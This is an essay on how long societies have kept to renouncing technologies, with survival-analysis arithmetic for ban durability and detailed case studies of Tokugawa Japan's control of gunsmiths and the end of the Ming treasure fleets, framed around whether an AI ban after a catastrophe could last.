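# How long societies have kept to giving up a technology after disaster or fear, and whether a ban on AI after a catastrophe could last

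## What it means to give up a technology, and how to measure how long it lasts

A renunciation is a deliberate decision to stop or severely restrict a technology, taken by people who are able to make or use it. The Ming court in China, for example, stopped sending out its great ocean fleets in the fifteenth century. Modern governments have abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, signed treaties against biological weapons and decided to shut working nuclear power plants. Some of these decisions followed a disaster, others followed the fear of one, and they have lasted for very different lengths of time.

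The record bears on whether people who survived a catastrophe caused by AI would refuse to build it again, and for how long. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) write that if an AI system killed half of humanity, "surely the survivors would agree to permanently ban the use of AI systems". They are much less confident that the ban would last. To protect humanity, it would have to hold for thousands of years, so it would have to be an equilibrium, an arrangement that no party has good reason to leave. None of the accident-driven restrictions they cite has shaped a technology for a thousand years. *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply by Sterri and Skjelbred, also treats starting a ban and maintaining it as separate problems, since a ban needs enough support to come into force and then a continued willingness to enforce it.

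A post-AI taboo would be a lasting refusal by the survivors of a catastrophe to rebuild advanced AI. People keep a taboo because breaking it seems unthinkable or shameful, whatever they lose by keeping it. Nobody has observed a post-AI taboo, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. We first have to decide which cases count and what to measure in them.

### What counts as giving up

People who never took up a technology have not given it up. *Paths Untaken*, a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022), includes two examples. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but they had not been refusing to use it. In England, mechanised sawmills did not catch on for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. That was restraint of a sort, but nobody had decided to give anything up.

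Other technologies fade because something else is more profitable. *Technologies in Decline* (Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes decline that somebody actively pursues from decline that merely emerges, as when e-mail took business from the postal services. Only the first kind can be a renunciation. The two are often hard to tell apart because cost and fear tend to occur together. Maas, for example, attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both.

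A society may also lose a technology it would gladly have kept. *Introducing the North Water* recounts that the Inughuit, hunters in north-west Greenland, no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows or fishing spears when outsiders met them again in the 1810s. According to *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, they had stopped building kayaks and other gear that needed wood after a period of isolation, while their population was falling. They had not decided to give up kayaks, and in the 1860s a small party of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to build them again.

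Writers on the subject often use broader terms than "renunciation". Maas's "restraint" is a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for the "relinquishment" of technologies too dangerous to develop. Both terms also cover technologies that nobody has built yet. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would be giving up a technology that already worked, so "renunciation" fits their case better.

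A moratorium differs from a renunciation because people intend to lift it once a stated condition is met. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a moratorium on advanced AI that might last years, decades or centuries, until humanity has justified confidence that further development will not cause a catastrophe. If the condition is never met, an outside observer could not tell the moratorium from a renunciation.

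### What people give up, and why

A society can give up using a thing, making it, improving it, or knowing how to make it. Biological weapons show the difference between giving up use and giving up making. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the prohibition to developing, producing and stockpiling them. Nuclear weapons illustrate a limit on improvement. States that had them kept them, but Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), thinks bans on testing have probably helped to stop them growing more powerful. He notes that the largest bomb ever exploded went off in 1961. The mildest AI ban that Cappelen and colleagues consider would also limit improvement. It would leave fairly powerful systems in use and forbid research into stronger ones, and they worry that the line between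 the two would be fuzzy.

Knowledge is harder to give up on purpose, though it may be lost through neglect. Much of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people keep through practice and that disappears when they stop, even if their documents survive. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the recollections of bomb designers to argue that such skill is crucial to nuclear weapons. Their article in The Independent recounts how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory came to need several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work ceased and no new generation learned it, the world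 would, in an important though qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, ranks forms of disarmament by how costly and difficult they would be to reverse. They range from dismantling warheads but keeping everything else, including the components, to giving up both the weapons and the means of producing them. Reversal is never impossible, because a state that wants the weapons badly enough, regardless of time and expense, will probably get them. Ritchie therefore considers both capacity (materials, expertise and facilities) and intent, since rearming requires both. So a ban may last because people do not want the technology or because they can no longer make it, and we cannot tell which from the number of years alone.

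Why a society gave up a technology is harder to establish than what it gave up. A disaster or the fear of one may prompt the decision, but so may a quite different motive that people later describe as fear. In Maas's survey, the main cause was sometimes political instability, infighting between institutions or diplomatic haggling, and only a few decisions seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. Conversely, when a state declines a weapon out of caution, later observers tend to assume that the weapon could never have worked. Some cases in the survey are disputed, such as the 250-year ban on firearms that Maas credits to Tokugawa Japan. The motive affects how long a ban is likely to last, because a ban that actually rested on expense has little to sustain it once the technology becomes cheaper.

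### One ban, several lengths

There are at least three ways to measure how long a renunciation lasted. The first is to count from the decision to its formal end, when the rule lapses or is repealed. The second is to count from the decision to its effective end, when people again make or use the technology on a meaningful scale, whether or not the rule still stands. The third is to count from the day people actually stopped to the day they started again, regardless of the rule.

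Different measures of how long a renunciation lasted can give very different answers. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against developing biological weapons and then, as Heninger points out, went on developing them. The treaty has lasted half a century, but in practice the Soviet renunciation lasted no time at all. Cloud seeding, the practice of treating clouds to make them rain, has a similar history on a smaller scale. Koretsky's research, as Maastricht University (2019) reports it, found that the public came to see a farming tool as a means of harming civilians, which forced a change of policy. Cloud seeding is still practised today. A technology can also stay out of use after its ban is repealed, because the repeal does not bring back workers who have retired.

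It is also hard to measure how long a country has given up nuclear power. A phase-out is a decision to close existing nuclear plants, at once or by a set date, usually with a ban on new ones, so the plants may run for years after the decision. Even the start and end of a simple pause are debatable. Heninger writes that the United States built no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, but concedes in a footnote that this is not quite fair. Those 45 years run from the start of work on one plant, Shearon Harris, to the completion of a reactor at another, Vogtle Unit 3. Work on the Vogtle reactor began in 2013, so the gap between construction starts was 35 years. Work on another reactor, Watts Bar Unit 2, began in 1973 and finished only in 2016. Cappelen and colleagues treat the gap as still open, writing that no American plant has been built from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident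 of 1979, but this overlooks Vogtle.

### Bans that have not ended, and bans that nobody remembers

Many renunciations are still in force, so the time they have lasted so far is only a minimum. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they call these cases censored. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that these patients' true survival times are unknown, and that the usual pattern of many early deaths and few late ones adds to the difficulty. Prinja, Gupta and Verma (2010) warn in *Censoring in Clinical Trials* that the ordinary ways of taking an average are of no use when some cases are censored.

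Suppose that one ban ended after 10 years, another after 30, and a third still stands after 60. The reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by the total years the bans have been in force, which here is two in 100, or 2% a year. If that risk is constant, such a ban lasts 50 years on average. Averaging only the two finished bans gives 20 years, which is too low because it leaves out the longest-lasting ban. Treating the third ban as if it ended today gives 33 years, which is also too low because that ban is still in force.

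A formula of this kind can't correct for a biased sample. Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back from a technology, because failures of arms control are more memorable than machines that nobody built. That is plausible, but the known cases probably make restraint seem to last longer than it usually does, because researchers look for examples of restraint and find the well-known ones. Maas has a list of about 160 candidates, many still needing investigation, and AI Impacts, a research group, began its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming and asking around. Searches like these are unlikely to turn up a province that banned a machine and relented three years later.

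A list of bans now in force will also contain too many long-lasting ones, because a longer ban is in force on more days. If societies began equal numbers of five-year and hundred-year bans, spread evenly over time, the hundred-year bans in force on any given day would outnumber the five-year ones by twenty to one. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* records three cases as investigated, and all three run "to Present".

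### The arithmetic of lasting

The annual reversal risk, p, is the chance that a renunciation still in force at the start of a year is reversed during that year. The chance of lasting one year is 1 − p, and if p never changes, the chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains, in a different context, that this is the simplest model in survival analysis and that it also describes radioactive decay, so we can speak of a renunciation's half-life.

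Small changes in p, the chance that a ban ends in any given year, make a large difference to how likely it is to last. If p is 2%, a ban has a 13% chance of lasting a century, but if p is 0.5%, the chance is 61%.

| Annual reversal risk | Half-life | Chance of 50 years | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 36% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
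| 0.1% | 693 years | 95% | 90% | 37% |

The fifty-year column matters because, by Heninger's estimate, most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about that length. More than a third of bans with a 2% annual risk of failure would last fifty years, so a single ban that has done so is poor evidence that its risk is low enough for it to last a century, let alone a millennium. A half-life is also a generous measure of durability, because a ban has only an even chance of lasting that long. The period it has an 80% chance of surviving is about a third as long, or some 45 years at an annual risk of 0.5%.

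A ban is less likely to last when several polities, self-governing societies that can each decide whether to keep it, must all do so. If ten polities each independently run a 0.5% risk of abandoning the ban every year, each has a 0.61 chance of keeping it for a century. The chance that all ten do is 0.61 to the tenth power, or 0.7%. One polity has the same chance of keeping the ban for a thousand years, because both cases involve a thousand yearly opportunities to give way. Extra polities protect the technology in the way that extra copies protect data, since one polity that rebuilds it is enough to bring it back.

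Both assumptions behind these figures, constant risk and independence, are simplifications. Risk might fall with age as people lose the skill or get used to doing without it. Under Lindy's law, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) sets out mathematically, a thing's expected remaining life grows in proportion to its present age. If the two are equal, the annual risk is two divided by the age in years, or 4% for a ban of fifty years and 1% for one of two hundred. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that any constant risk, however small, drives the chance of survival towards zero, whereas a risk that shrinks fast enough leaves some chance of lasting for ever. If a ban's annual risk of failing began at 2% and fell each year by a fiftieth of its current level, its total risk over all future time would equal that of fifty years at a constant 2%, and its chance of never failing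 would be 36%.

However, a fall in the rate at which bans end does not prove that any ban has grown stronger. If half the bans in a group have a 2% risk of ending each year and the other half have a 0.5% risk, about four-fifths of those that survive a century will be from the lower-risk half. The average yearly risk among the survivors will have dropped from 1.25% to under 0.8%, even though the risk for each ban has stayed the same.

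The risk that a ban will fail may also rise over time. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that research would continue under a ban on deploying AI, and that the temptation to use the results would grow as the systems improved. In Heninger's model, the risk is concentrated at the handover between generations, because each new generation must be persuaded that the institution is worth keeping. If a handover came every 25 years and each had a 10% chance of failing, a ban would have a 66% chance of lasting a century and a 1.5% chance of lasting a millennium.

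Assuming that the polities are independent is no safer. If all ten shared the same memories and pressures so completely that they kept or broke the ban together, their joint chance of lasting a century would be 61%, the same as for one alone. If their outcomes were only partly linked, the chance would fall between 61% and the figure for independent polities. Rivalry can also raise the risk in all of them before anyone has broken the ban, because each suspects that another is about to rebuild. Requiring all ten to hold may be too strict, however. If the other nine can detect a breach and stop it before the technology is working again, we should instead estimate the chance of a breach that they miss or cannot stop, which could be much smaller than the chance of any breach.

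## State control of gunsmiths in Tokugawa Japan

A ban is easier to keep when one government rules everybody who could break it and no outside rival is waiting to profit. Japan came close to meeting both conditions under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who held power from 1603 to 1868. Their government, the shogunate, sat at Edo, now Tokyo. Beneath the shogun, more than two hundred lords ran their own domains, with their own soldiers and arsenals. The shogunate decided who could make guns and who could order them, and Japan fought no serious war between the late 1630s and the 1860s. The restriction was real, but it covered less than popular accounts suggest and fell more heavily on the makers of guns than on their owners. Maas counts it as a ban on firearms, and other writers cite it as proof that a society can give up a weapon that works, but historians of Japan mostly disagree.

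### Guns before the Tokugawa

In the traditional account, guns reached Japan in 1543, when Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at Tanegashima, an island in the far south. The island's lord, Tokitaka, bought two of their matchlock muskets, which fire when the trigger lowers a smouldering cord onto the powder. He ordered a sword maker to copy them, and "tanegashima" became a general word for a musket, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan* from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. The account comes from a chronicle of 1606 that glorifies Tokitaka's family, and some historians think smugglers brought guns from South-East Asia earlier.

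For some years guns were so scarce that lords gave them to each other as presents. *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, Murase's (村瀬) undergraduate thesis on the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, collects early reports of their use. In 1550 a courtier in Kyoto recorded a single soldier's death by gunshot in his diary. Five years later the Takeda family sent 300 guns to one castle. The warlord Oda Nobunaga gave 500 to his rearguard in 1570 and had at least 1,000 at the battle of Nagashino in 1575. When his successor Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30 per cent of the Japanese forces.

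Several places had learned to make guns, chiefly Sakai, a port near Osaka, and Kunitomo, a village in the Nagahama district beside Lake Biwa. Smiths from Kunitomo went with the army that besieged Osaka in 1614 and repaired its guns. The Japanese of 1600 could make guns and fight with them, so any later restraint was a choice.

### What the sword hunt of 1588 collected

Hideyoshi, who ended more than a century of civil war, ordered peasants in 1588 to hand over their weapons. The first article of the order, known as the sword hunt, lists swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms, but Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, concludes from the work of Japanese historians that it was not a general disarmament. The second article mentions only swords and short swords, and the historians Hisashi Fujiki and Kōichi Takei argue that Hideyoshi chiefly wanted to stop peasants from wearing them.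 A pair of swords was to be the mark of a warrior. Other orders from his government expressly let peasants keep guns for shooting boar, deer and other animals that ate the crops.

The surviving tallies support this reading. Officials in Kaga province took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and recorded no guns. In the Senboku district in 1590 they took 250 swords and 2,730 short swords but only 26 guns, less than 1% of the weapons collected. It is more likely that nobody looked hard for guns than that the villages had few, since officials who did look in the seventeenth century found large numbers of them.

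### Licensing the makers

Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of Japan at the Battle of Sekigahara in 1600. Many of the lords under him had fought against him there, and he could not take their arsenals without another war, but he could control the people who made new guns.

The usual account dates the system to 1607, when the shogunate made Nagahama its only authorised centre for making guns and powder. Smiths there could not move to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to Edo before they sold a gun. A gun magistrate enforced the rules. By about 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones worked under this supervision, and from 1632 similar magistrates oversaw powder and ammunition.

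Idle gunsmiths endanger such a system because they will look for other customers. The shogunate therefore paid them whether or not they made guns. According to Murase, the village of Kunitomo received 174 koku of rice a year from about 1615. A koku was roughly what one person ate in a year. The headmen kept 90 koku, which left very little for each of the other smiths. The smiths asked for orders, but officials refused. The smiths then offered to give up the stipend in return for work, and the shogunate agreed to buy guns worth 580 koku a year. It was now their main customer. The value of its orders fell from 501 gold ryō in 1672 to 300 and later to 200, and some smiths turned to metal inlay or making fireworks.

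The annual orders are better attested than the decree that supposedly founded the system. The decree, a letter dated 1608, outlines the whole system by forbidding the smiths to work in other provinces and promising them incomes if they come home. Murase doubts that it is genuine. Nobody has the original, and the copy comes from village elders who produced it in a dispute in 1812. The letter also refers to four elders, although that arrangement began only in the 1630s, and the elders had good reason to trace their authority to Ieyasu.

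Nagahama did not keep a monopoly either, since Sakai went on making guns and smiths who left Nagahama could find work there. However, the shogunate ruled Sakai directly, and its magistrates required the smiths to report their business. *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (Yabuta 藪田, 2023), a study of the town's blade smiths and gunsmiths, describes an agreement that the gunsmiths signed in 1696. They had to report orders for large guns (those firing a ball of about 38 grams or more) at once, and orders for smaller guns every month. At the end of the year, their elders sent the magistrate in Osaka a full account, including sales and repairs.

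Officials took these reports seriously. In 1743 the shogun's governor at Osaka Castle heard that two Sakai smiths had accepted an order for 800 new guns from the lord of Himeji. Officials questioned the smiths and found that the lord actually wanted 250 old guns repaired. From then on the smiths had to submit a written statement about any order for 50 guns or more.

Licensing at home would have achieved little if the lords could have bought guns abroad. In the 1630s the shogunate closed off most foreign trade. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon confined the Dutch to an islet in Nagasaki harbour. To control the lords directly, it also required them from 1635 to spend regular periods in Edo, with an expensive retinue, and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the roads watched for guns entering the city and for lords' wives trying to leave.

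Even so, Sendai, a rich domain in the north, got round the controls. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, its lord secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up a hidden gun works, which operated until the nineteenth century. The shogunate never kept the skill in one place. But gunmaking was conspicuous because it needed forges, trained men and a great deal of fuel (one Sakai workshop bought 820 bales of charcoal in 1843), so a lord could hide a workshop more easily than the arming of a large force.

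### How many guns the smiths made

The figures for Nagahama are 53 large matchlocks and 334 small ones up to 1673, and about 35 large and 250 small in the early eighteenth century. Some writers treat these as totals for the whole of 1625 to 1673 and 1706 to 1714. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a post by the blogger lupusyonderboy, presents them as standing orders, with the large guns one year and the small ones the next. The post draws on Noel Perrin, the American professor of English who made the case famous.

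The second reading is much more likely. Under the first, Nagahama would have made about eight guns a year before 1673 and about 32 a year afterwards, so output would have quadrupled during an acknowledged slump. Murase mentions a single order for 100 guns in 1633, which would have been a quarter of the output for half a century. The prices would also be implausibly high. At eight guns a year, the 501 ryō of 1672 comes to more than 60 ryō a gun, whereas in 1751 nine Sakai smiths repaired 150 guns for 108 ryō. If the figures are standing orders, they average about 190 guns a year before 1673 and about 140 afterwards, a fall of roughly a quarter.

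Modern accounts disagree about how many guns Sakai made around 1700. Some say about 500 a year and others fewer than 50, yet both cite the same page of a book by the historian Takehisa Udagawa. A 1694 register that Yabuta examined lists the orders Sakai received from the provinces each year from 1652. Orders fell throughout that period to below 500 a year, or five to seven for each of the town's 70 to 100 gunsmithing households. These figures count orders rather than finished guns, and the register does not separate new guns from repairs.

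The lower figure may be "fewer than 500" with a zero missing, or it may come from a later list that covers sixteen of the years from 1708 to 1742. That list includes new guns in only four years, 40 or 50 at a time, and the rest is repair work. But its smallest order is for 40 guns, so the smiths probably left out small orders. The reliable figure for 1700 is a little under 500 orders, an unknown share of which were repairs.

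Yabuta calls the first half of the eighteenth century an age of repair. The lord of Takatori alone sent in 349 guns for repair in four separate years. This was bad for gunsmiths who wanted to sell new guns. But lords would be unlikely to pay to recondition weapons they had renounced, so the repairs are evidence against the view that Japan had given up guns.

After that the trade recovered. The order books of the Inoue, a gunsmithing house in Sakai, cover 1752 to 1871 and show new orders rising from about 30 guns a year to more than 200 in the early 1840s. Hayashi (林, 2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, a project to reconstruct matchlock making in computer graphics, notes that the town's old leading houses were declining as the Inoue grew, so the Inoue's growth may not represent the whole town. But Yabuta's totals for the whole town suggest a general revival, and in the early 1860s one of the old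 houses, the Enami, had the most orders of any house.

| Years | Makers | What the figure counts | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1673 | Nagahama | Shogunate's standing order, in alternate years | 53 large, 334 small |
| Early 1700s | Nagahama | The same | about 35 large, 250 small |
| 1653 | Sakai | Orders, probably including repairs | 3,883 |
| 1657 | Sakai | The same | 2,483 |
| About 1690 | Sakai | The same | under 500 |
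| 1708–1742 | Sakai | New guns on a list of large orders | 40 to 50, in four years only |
| 1752 | Inoue house, Sakai | New guns ordered | 29 |
| Early 1840s | Inoue house, Sakai | New guns ordered in a year | over 200 |
| 1861–1863 | Sakai | Orders | over 1,500 |

### Perrin's thesis

Perrin's 1979 book, also called *Giving Up the Gun*, presents Japan as history's one case of successfully turning back the clock, according to Kirkus Reviews (1979). Japanese smiths had improved on the European musket, for instance with a cover that let a matchlock fire in the rain, and by 1575 Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's. After 1637, the Japanese turned away from guns for over two hundred years, though they did so slowly and never formally banned them.

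The strongest version of Perrin's argument that the facts support is a good one. Japan in 1600 was heavily armed and had excellent gunsmiths, so ignorance cannot explain the decline that followed. Orders at Sakai fell by more than four-fifths in forty years, and gun design stood still. The Dutch gave the shogun flintlocks, which strike their own spark and need no burning cord, but nobody adopted them. In 1855 an American naval officer, John Rodgers, landed on Tanegashima and reported that the islanders "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms". Japan suffered no disaster as a result during two centuries of peace. Perrin explained the decline partly by class and taste. The warriors, or samurai, who were around 6% of the population, prized swordsmanship and resented a weapon with which a farmer could kill a nobleman after a little practice. If a proud military elite could do without its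 most effective weapon, then progress in weapons can be resisted, and readers in 1979 could easily apply this to nuclear weapons.

Writers on both sides of the American gun control debate have used the story, and both sides assume that Japan's guns disappeared. Enomoto shows that supporters of gun control cite Japan as a model, while opponents such as David Kopel reply that only an isolated dictatorship could have eliminated guns.

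### The guns in the villages

Guns remained in Tokugawa Japan. From the 1980s, Japanese historians, including Manabu Tsukamoto, Fujiki and Takei, searched domain records and found guns in every class of society. Outside Japan, David Howell reached a similar conclusion and treated village guns as a kind of farm implement. One estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period. It is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be much higher.

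Many of these guns belonged to peasants. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, according to records Enomoto cites, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and the domain's warriors held 200. In part of his domain, the lord of Kumamoto counted 1,630 peasants' guns in 1634 and 2,173 seven years later. On Shiiba mountain, where people lived by hunting, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns by 1836. Some peasants got their guns back even after the Shimabara and Amakusa rising of 1637–38, a peasant war in which the rebels shot well enough to hold off a much larger army. The lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the survivors in his territory, but his successor returned them in 1639.

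The government confiscated roughly half of the villages' guns in some places, which weakens the case against Perrin a little. The Matsumoto figure comes from a survey the shogunate ordered to find unlicensed guns. Of the 1,040 guns in Tsukamoto's breakdown, the inspectors licensed 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500. In the domain of Kishū, they confiscated about 8,000 and left about 7,000. The government never tried to take all the villages' guns, and farmers soon wanted replacements for the ones it took.

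Villages and domains controlled the remaining guns. Each village kept track of its own licences, and the domain kept a register. Enomoto describes one man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but his neighbours judged him selfish and gave it to somebody they trusted. Villagers sealed guns that were no longer in use, and they had to inform the domain if they wanted to repair or replace a gun.

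Peasants rose against their lords many times under the Tokugawa, but when they brought guns they fired them as signals, and lords rarely fired on protesters. Fujiki and Takei describe this as a tacit agreement. A lord who shot his own peasants would lose his standing with the rest, and peasants who shot at officials would turn a negotiation over taxes into a war they could not win. The shogunate backed the agreement with threats, such as a 1610 ordinance that set the death penalty for every member of a village that took up bows, spears or guns in a quarrel over land or water.

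### What Japan gave up, and why

The Japanese never gave up owning guns, but they stopped using them against one another in war from 1638 until the 1860s, about 225 years. They also stopped improving them for nearly as long. MLIT notes that Japan did not develop flintlocks, percussion caps or breech-loaders, and that the matchlock was its only handheld firearm until 1854. This is slightly overstated, because there were imported curiosities and a few experiments, but soldiers carried no other firearm.

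Two historians quoted by lupusyonderboy think Japan did not renounce guns. In a review of Perrin, Conrad Totman wrote, "Guns went out of style because war ended." Peter Lorge thought that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant and that nobody had reversed it. Alexander Astroth rejects peace as the explanation. He thinks gun manufacture and innovation ceased because the shogunate "deliberately put an end to" them in order to keep guns from the lords.

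Peace must explain some of the change in gun orders at Sakai, but it cannot explain all of it, because orders collapsed and then recovered while the country stayed at peace from 1638 until the 1860s. Sakai received 3,883 orders in 1653, fifteen years after the last war ended. According to Tsukamoto, the two sharpest falls in production came later and followed new restrictions on village guns, first around Edo from 1657 and then nationwide in the 1680s. In 1746 the magistrates opened a new market by allowing Sakai to make guns for peasants and hunters. Orders followed policy fairly closely, as we would expect if Astroth is right. But he overstates the effect of policy, since manufacture never ceased, and the lords may also have ordered fewer guns in the 1670s simply because their arsenals were full.

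His case is stronger on innovation, and the best evidence comes from Kunitomo. In 1818 a smith there named Ikkansai repaired a Dutch air gun that other craftsmen had failed to fix, and the following year he built one of his own. A lord who had ordered one urged discretion because he expected the shogunate to ban such a weapon if word spread. Murase records that the ban came in 1820, by which time Ikkansai had made about fourteen. The ban shows that the shogunate was willing to suppress a new design, but a single incident cannot account for two centuries of little innovation. For most of that time, smiths had a captive customer and falling orders, so they had little reason to invent anything.

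The evidence that samurai held guns in contempt is thin. Between 1608 and 1621 eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 manuals, and Ieyasu was a famous shot. From 1620 the shoguns opened the New Year with a ceremonial volley, and lords on the road to Edo paraded their gunners with their spearmen. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* describes how muskets became marks of rank because they were rare. Status therefore preserved the gun but discouraged changes to it, since a ceremonial weapon needs fine decoration more than a better lock. Perrin's point still has some merit. As lupusyonderboy observes, the largest samurai rebellion of the following era broke out within a year of a ban on wearing swords in public, and it is hard to imagine a rebellion over muskets.

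The shogunate controlled gunsmiths mainly because it feared armed lords and bandits. Nobody in power seems to have thought the gun itself too terrible to use. The Tokugawa case is therefore evidence of how long a ruler can hold back a technology for his own security when he controls the makers and has no rival abroad, but not of how long horror at a technology lasts.

### How the restraint wore away

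The conditions began to change before the dates usually given for the end of the story. In the late eighteenth century Russian ships appeared in the north, and the shogunate's reforms of the 1790s encouraged the warriors to resume military training. Yabuta thinks Japan then entered a period of rearmament. The Inoue order books support this. Up to the 1820s, orders grew mostly for medium-sized guns. From the mid-1840s, orders for large guns increased, including some that fired a ball of 100 monme, or about 375 grams.

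The licensing system was meanwhile weakening from within. In 1811 Ikkansai accepted an order for a heavy gun directly from the lord of Hikone. The elders of Kunitomo, who claimed the right to handle all such orders, accused him of breaking Ieyasu's law and took the case to the gun magistrate in Edo. The judges ruled against the elders, finding that they had lived off their privileges and let the village decline. Licensed smiths had also been too slow and too restricted to supply the countryside, so unlicensed smiths had supplied it instead. Inspectors who toured the region around Edo in 1838 and 1839 found hidden guns in 498 villages. They registered most of the guns and punished almost nobody.

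From the 1840s the tacit agreement not to shoot people also broke down. Gangs of landless men and masterless samurai roamed the region, and villagers who had kept guns for shooting boar began using them against robbers. By the 1860s villages were asking for military training, and the shogunate was calling up peasant hunters to fight rebels.

Foreign weapons ended what remained of the shogunate's control over gunsmiths. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan publicly drilled troops near Edo using Western methods and firearms. The shogunate hired him, and its orders to Kunitomo dwindled, then stopped after 1851. By then it was too poor to rearm on its own, and, as Astroth recounts, it began urging the lords to make the guns it had spent two centuries keeping from them. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with a squadron of warships and demanded that Japan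 open its ports. The domains rushed to arm themselves. Sakai's trade in matchlocks peaked in the early 1860s and collapsed after 1865, when buyers switched to imported rifles. In 1868 a coalition of domains, some of them old enemies of the Tokugawa, defeated the shogunate in a war fought with modern weapons.

The restraint has no formal end date because no general ban ever existed. Its effective end depends on what we count. New orders for guns had recovered by the early nineteenth century, the freeze on design ended between 1841 and 1854, and armies again used guns in civil war in the 1860s. The part of the restraint that depended on isolation ended fastest. The government that had imposed it fell only fifteen years after Perry arrived, and modern states under military threat have sometimes broken their undertakings even faster.

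For two centuries the lack of improvement in guns hardly mattered, since everyone in Japan was equally out of date. But by the time Perry arrived, Western armies had moved from matchlocks to flintlocks and then to percussion caps and rifled barrels, and the shogunate had neither comparable weapons nor an industry that could produce them. The gun controls alone did not cause its fall, since it was also in debt and faced hostility from the stronger domains. But the controls, which had protected it from the lords, left it dependent on them when a stronger foreign enemy arrived.

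Japan caught up quickly because foreigners had kept developing guns and were ready to sell them. After 1868 the new government also fitted thousands of stored matchlocks with modern firing mechanisms. But the few smiths at Kunitomo who tried to copy Western rifles could not match them on price or output. In 1872 twenty-two smiths there petitioned to continue their trade, and the authorities let them make only hunting guns. Japanese smiths still forge swords in the traditional way, but Hayashi reports that nobody now makes matchlocks, and the old masters guarded their methods so closely that researchers are still working some of them out. The craft had survived two and a half centuries of state control, with its orders and stipends, but died out once better guns were freely on sale.

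## Breaking up the fleet: the end of the Ming ocean voyages

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, sent out seven large fleets between 1405 and 1433 and never sent another. The officials who ended the voyages abolished naval posts, broke up or converted ships and sent crews to work on the canals, so a later emperor who wanted to resume the voyages would have had to start again. Two centuries later, the Tokugawa shogunate instead kept its gunsmiths employed so that it could watch them.

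The decision to stop sending state fleets was separate from the haijin, or "sea ban", which forbade private overseas trade. The haijin was already 34 years old when the first fleet sailed, and smuggling spread soon after the last one returned. Popular accounts often confuse the two policies and treat the end of the voyages as the moment when China withdrew from the sea.

### The seven voyages

The voyages began under the Yongle emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew in a civil war and wanted foreign rulers to recognise him. Many civil officials had stayed loyal to the nephew, so the emperor relied on eunuchs, castrated men who served in the palace and answered to him. One of them, Zheng He, commanded the fleets. Ming soldiers had captured him as a boy in Yunnan, in south-western China, and he had served the future emperor ever since.

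*The Zheng He Voyages* (Wade, 2004) lists orders recorded in the court's annals for more than 1,700 ships between 1403 and 1408, including 48 "treasure ships", the largest class. The biggest expeditions carried 27,000 to 30,000 people. Estimates of the largest fleet range from 208 to 317 ships. The lower figure comes from Zhang Jian's (張箭, 2014) *羅懋登《西洋記》所誇大之鄭和下西洋規模研究*, a study of how a novelist exaggerated the voyages, and the higher from Yang Wei's article for Education About Asia (2014). By comparison, the Dutch East India Company sent 181 ships to Asia between 1602 and 1620.

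The first three fleets sailed through South-East Asia to the ports of south-west India. The fourth, which set out in 1413, went on to Hormuz in the Persian Gulf, and the fifth reached East Africa and came home with giraffes. The fleets carried silk, porcelain and iron abroad and brought back spices, medicines and rare woods. Wade calls the voyages gunboat diplomacy, and the evidence supports him better than it supports Yang Wei, who describes them as largely peaceful diplomacy and trade. Zheng He's men reported killing 5,000 people at Palembang in Sumatra in 1407, and in 1411 they stormed a royal city in Ceylon and carried its king off to China. Wade probably overstates the number of soldiers, since the one detailed total he gives also includes sailors and clerks. Even so, the fleet was clearly an effective instrument of power when the court gave it up.

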